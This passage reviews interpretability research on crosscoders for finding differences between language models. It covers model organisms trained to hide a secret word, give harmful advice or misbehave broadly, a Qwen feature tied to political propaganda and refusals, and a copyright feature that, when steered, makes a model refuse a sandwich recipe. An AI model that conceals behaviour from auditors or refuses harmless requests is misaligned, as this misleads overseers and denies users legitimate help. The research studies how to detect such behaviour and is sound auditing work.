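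The other problem, Latent Decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder uses a chat-only feature for a concept and reconstructs the same concept in the base model with other features. The penalty doesn't discourage this. A shared feature with strength 2 and a norm of 1 in each model adds λ × 2 × (1 + 1) = 4λ to the loss. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with strength 2 and norm 1, add the same total, 2λ + 2λ.

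Their test, Latent Scaling, measures how much of a supposedly chat-only feature remains in the base model. It finds the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β*f*(*x*)*d*₂ − *y*(*x*)‖²

where *f*(*x*) is the feature's strength on input *x*. To detect Complete Shrinkage, *y*(*x*) is the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. To detect Latent Decoupling, it is the reconstruction itself. In both cases, the result is the ratio of β for the base model to β for the chat model. Minder and colleagues treat a feature as truly chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

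Most of the 3,176 features failed. Some of the crosscoder's chat-only features even had exactly the same direction as a base-only feature. Similar problems appeared in another team's crosscoder and in models from the Llama 3 family.

The remedy is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which ranks features by their strength multiplied by the sum of the two norms, keeps a fixed number active per batch, and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on norms, training no longer pushes a small but useful base direction to zero. Splitting a concept into two features also becomes wasteful because it uses two of the limited places for active features. For a fair comparison, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ. At every cut-off they tried, more of these features passed the test than of the original chat-only features. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026)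 uses BatchTopK for the same reason.

### What is specific to the chat model

The chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder were mostly easy to interpret. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, and another to stereotypes about groups of people. Others respond to false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings, missing information, jokes, and requests for answers of a certain length.

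Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect the chat model's behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Over nine tokens near the start of a reply, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. In the original crosscoder, the low-Δ half did better than the high-Δ half, so Δ could not be used to identify which features mattered.

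The features don't capture the whole difference between the models. Using all of them closed 78% of the gap near the start of replies but only 59% over full replies. The part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over full replies than the features did.

About 40% of the chat-only features activate mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Copying the chat model's activations only at these markers worked at least as well as adding the better half of the features. Much of what distinguishes a chat model may therefore depend on a few positions in the text.

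A feature that passes Latent Scaling may still not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned during fine-tuning from an old one that has become active in different contexts.

### Reserving features for each model

Two models from different developers can differ in layer size and in how they split text into tokens. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) aligned the two models' activations by matching stretches of text. If one model treats "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the method pairs the activations at "1989" with those at "9", where the second model has processed the whole number. This worked for more than 99% of the texts they checked.

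Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Even with BatchTopK, an ordinary crosscoder found no features that belonged entirely to one model. On average, the 500 features most biased towards Llama still had 11% of their combined norm in Qwen. They therefore built the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which reserves 5% of its 131,072 features for each model and shares the other 90%. A reserved feature receives input from only one model and can reconstruct only that model's activations.

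On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. The DFC also usually wrongly labelled more features as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because they are looking for possible safety problems, and further tests can remove false alarms.

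Real models have no list of true concepts, so the researchers checked exclusivity by trying to transfer each feature to the other model. They trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to translate the feature's direction. They then steered each model by adding its version of the direction to its activations while it wrote. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus this rating. The DFC's exclusive features scored 5 more often than the ordinary crosscoder's, many of which scored 1.

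A high score shows that this map failed to transfer the feature, which is weaker than showing that the other model has nothing equivalent. The map minimises the average error over many activations, so it may translate rare features badly. Steering individual features gave more specific evidence:

- **Qwen.** One feature controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Unsteered, Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Other features concern Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad.
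- **Llama.** Strengthening one feature turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority.
- **GPT-OSS-20B.** In a second comparison, this OpenAI model had a feature for refusing requests because of copyright. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented text instead of reproducing the protected work.
- **DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.** The other model in that comparison also had a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party.

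Across 30 prompts, steering with the main Qwen feature had almost no effect on Llama, and the American feature had almost none on Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen represents agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in a direction that has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still have a concept of those positions.

These are selected examples, and most features in the reserved sections did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depended on the training run. The broad Qwen feature appeared in all five DFCs trained with different random seeds or section sizes, the American feature in four, and the narrower Chinese political features in two or three.

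### Finding the effect of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sometimes changes only one narrow behaviour. To test interpretability methods, researchers use this kind of fine-tuning to build model organisms, which are models with a known, unusual behaviour. Such fine-tuning often changes the activations so little that using a feature to represent the change barely reduces a crosscoder's training loss.

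Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by adding the following term to the training objective:

‖(*b* − *a*) − (*D*₂ − *D*₁)*z*‖²

Here *a* and *b* are the activations of the base and fine-tuned models, *D*₁ and *D*₂ contain the features' directions in each model, and *z* contains the features' strengths. This term sets the shared features, which make up 20% of the dictionary, to zero, so the other features have to predict the difference between the models.

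To make the difference easier to find, Kassem and colleagues had the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000. They then ran all the prompts and answers through both models. By default, they also included the fine-tuning data where available, though they report similar results without it.

Tests of the method used ten model organisms based on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Two had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and the other about an abortion vote in Kansas. One gave hints about the secret word "gold" without saying it. One had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The other six had learned to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, and also misbehaved more broadly.

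For each organism, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared features that belonged most strongly to the fine-tuned model, judged by their norms. They counted a success if both steering with a feature and the texts that most activated it linked it to the trained behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared features. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features succeeded on four. For one with 200, the paper gives both four and five. This comparison did not include the DFC.

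Steering clearly succeeded with the cake organism, making it mention oven temperatures in response to unrelated prompts. Steering also made the base model endorse the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, a claim it normally rejected.

Other successes were less clear. Steering the "gold" model produced riddles but never made it reveal its word, though the texts that most activated the feature mentioned gold. In the cat organism, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. In the base model, it increased talk of dogs and dolphins as well as cats. The score of ten out of ten therefore means that the method found a relevant feature each time, but the feature did not always fully control the behaviour.

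The researchers also knew what behaviour to look for. In a more demanding test, they gave GPT-5.2 a feature's top texts and some steered answers and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. Its results were about as good as the best published results from an interactive method that lets an AI agent question the model, except on the cat organism, where the interactive method did better.

As a control, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Each non-shared feature had between 49.2% and 50.6% of its combined norm in one copy, so none looked exclusive to either copy. This control is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations. Fine-tuning one copy on ordinary text would better test whether the method flags harmless changes as important.

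### The same behaviour in models trained differently

How researchers build a model organism can also affect how easy its behaviour is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models, based on OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, to show one of three quirks: believing false facts about cakes, recommending Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts.

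For each quirk, they used three types of training data: example conversations, documents that imply the quirk, and pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They trained on each type alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. A seventh version added the quirk to OLMo's original preference training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often when the subject came up. Most models' rates were within six percentage points of the seventh version's.

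They then measured how readable each quirk was with four tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The score is how often its answers allow a second model to identify the quirk.
- Steering adds the average difference between the activations of the altered and original models. One language model guesses the quirk from the resulting text, and another rates the guess from 1 to 5.
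- The logit lens converts activation differences into probabilities for words, and the score is the total probability of words related to the quirk.
- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for how representations change from layer to layer.

Models with the same quirk showed it about equally often but differed widely in how easy they were to read. The version that learned the quirk during its original preference training was usually the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models on answers from other models with a quirk, and most of these were even harder to read than the models trained directly.

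| Models | Quirk identified by activation oracle |
|---|---|
| All models trained directly | 41.1% |
| Quirk added to the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Students of models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained on preferences | 5.6% |

Submarine models trained on synthetic data were generally harder to interpret than those trained on data from existing collections. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk clearly harder to identify in two, made it clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four.

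The main pattern had exceptions. The logit lens could read the Italian food quirk fairly well even in the version that was usually hard to read. The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Szablewski and colleagues excluded the submarine models trained on documents from the main results because the OLMo versions revealed the quirk in ordinary answers. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but they tested this only with the cake quirk, which was hard to read in most versions.

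The study did not test crosscoders, and sparse autoencoders gave too little useful signal to include in the main results. But it is still a reason for caution about Delta-Crosscoder's perfect score. The ten organisms behind that score all came from narrow fine-tuning of finished models, which may leave clearer traces than behaviour learned during a model's original training.

### What happens to old features

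*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a network can lose access to a feature when training moves on to other data. Its direction can rotate towards other features, which makes them harder to separate. The feature can fade, meaning its norm shrinks. Or it can remain intact while later layers no longer read it correctly. Retraining the later layers can repair this last kind of damage, but it can't recover information that the earlier layer no longer represents.

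To measure how cleanly a layer represents a feature, Masip and colleagues use the quantity that Ge and colleagues call dimensionality. Two features of norm 1 at a 60-degree angle each have a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If one feature's norm halves, its dimensionality falls to 0.5 and the other's rises to 0.94.

They analysed a simple model in which a readout *w* predicts the answer from the features. When training moves to a new task, the expected change in feature *i*'s direction is

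−η(Σⱼ γⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ − βᵢ)*w*

where η is the learning rate and γⱼ measures how much the readout relies on feature *j*. The average product of the strengths of features *i* and *j* on the new data is *s*ᵢⱼ, and βᵢ is the average product of feature *i*'s strength and the correct answer.

If feature *i* is never active in the new task, *s*ᵢⱼ and βᵢ are zero, so its direction doesn't change. An old feature is more at risk when it stays active but relates differently to the correct answer. This may explain why tasks of intermediate similarity interfere more than very similar or very different ones. In simulations, more readouts and more layers increased forgetting. Some training settings, such as weight decay, can also make unused features fade.

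Masip and colleagues then used crosscoders to study a vision transformer, not a language model. The transformer learned CIFAR-10 in five stages of two classes each, with a separate output layer for each pair. As accuracy on earlier classes fell, the norms of the features most important to those classes generally shrank, while overlap between features changed little. The norms rose after the second stage, however, probably because the first two pairs of classes relied on similar features.

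To test whether the old output layers had lost accuracy only because the features' directions had changed, the team built new layers from the changed directions. This restored accuracy for the first pair of classes but barely helped the others, which suggests that fading was the main cause. The test is not an independent check, however, because it relies on the crosscoder having tracked the features correctly. Latent Scaling would help show whether the features had faded or other crosscoder features had taken over their role.

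In two earlier layers, the important features became stronger as training continued. Features overlapped more when the network had to choose among all the classes instead of within each pair. Masip and colleagues call these results preliminary.

### Whether exclusivity comes from the models or the method

The number of exclusive features is a poor measure of how different two models are. In a DFC, researchers set this number in advance. If they reserve 5% for each model, each gets about 6,554 places, however much the models differ. In other crosscoders, the number depends on the cut-off. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared a standard transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. They counted 3,226 features exclusive to the standard model and 910 exclusive to the other. They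 used cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 for Δ, so a feature could count as exclusive to one model even if its norm in the other was 60% as large. The values of Δ didn't form clear groups that would suggest a better cut-off.

Chaudhari and colleagues also found that an ordinary crosscoder classified many features as shared although their directions in the two models were almost at right angles. They conclude that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models have in common. This doesn't necessarily follow, because the two models were trained separately, so their activation spaces have no common axes and the same concept could have unrelated directions in each. A large difference in direction is more informative when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights.

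A method that rewards sharing can produce the opposite picture. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary on four language models with about a billion weights each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They measured how evenly the models use a feature by

(Σ *n*ₘ)² / Σ *n*ₘ²

where *n*ₘ is the number of tokens on which model *m* selects the feature by itself. The value is 4 if all four models select it equally often and 1 if only one does. If one model selects it 300 times and the other three 100 times each, the value is 3. Most SharedSAE features were close to 4, while other methods applied to the same models produced many features with one-sided use.

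SharedSAE's training encourages this result because it requires the models to use the same set of features for each piece of text, and each model's feature strengths to help reconstruct the other models' activations. Still, the features kept much of their agreement when each model selected them independently, and the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in activations, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders. Many features that would count as exclusive under another method may therefore have a workable shared description.

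The small loss doesn't rule out important differences, because narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour greatly while hardly affecting how well a dictionary reconstructs the activations. Steering provides the best evidence that a particular feature reflects a real difference. For example, steering with Qwen's political feature changed Qwen's answers but had almost no effect on Llama.

Steering can also show that models differ in how they use a concept rather than in whether they have it. In Delta-Crosscoder's tests, adding the main misbehaviour feature's direction to the original models, before any fine-tuning, made them misbehave too. Their later layers could already respond to that direction, and fine-tuning seems to have made the models activate it more often.

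A count of exclusive features would be more informative with a baseline. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language varies between periods and languages, trains a null crosscoder with the same data and settings and compares the number of specific features in the two crosscoders. For fine-tuned language models, a useful baseline would be the same base model after an equal amount of fine-tuning on neutral text. Features that appear in several crosscoders trained with different seeds, but not in this baseline, would be the best candidates for concepts that the fine-tuning data changed.
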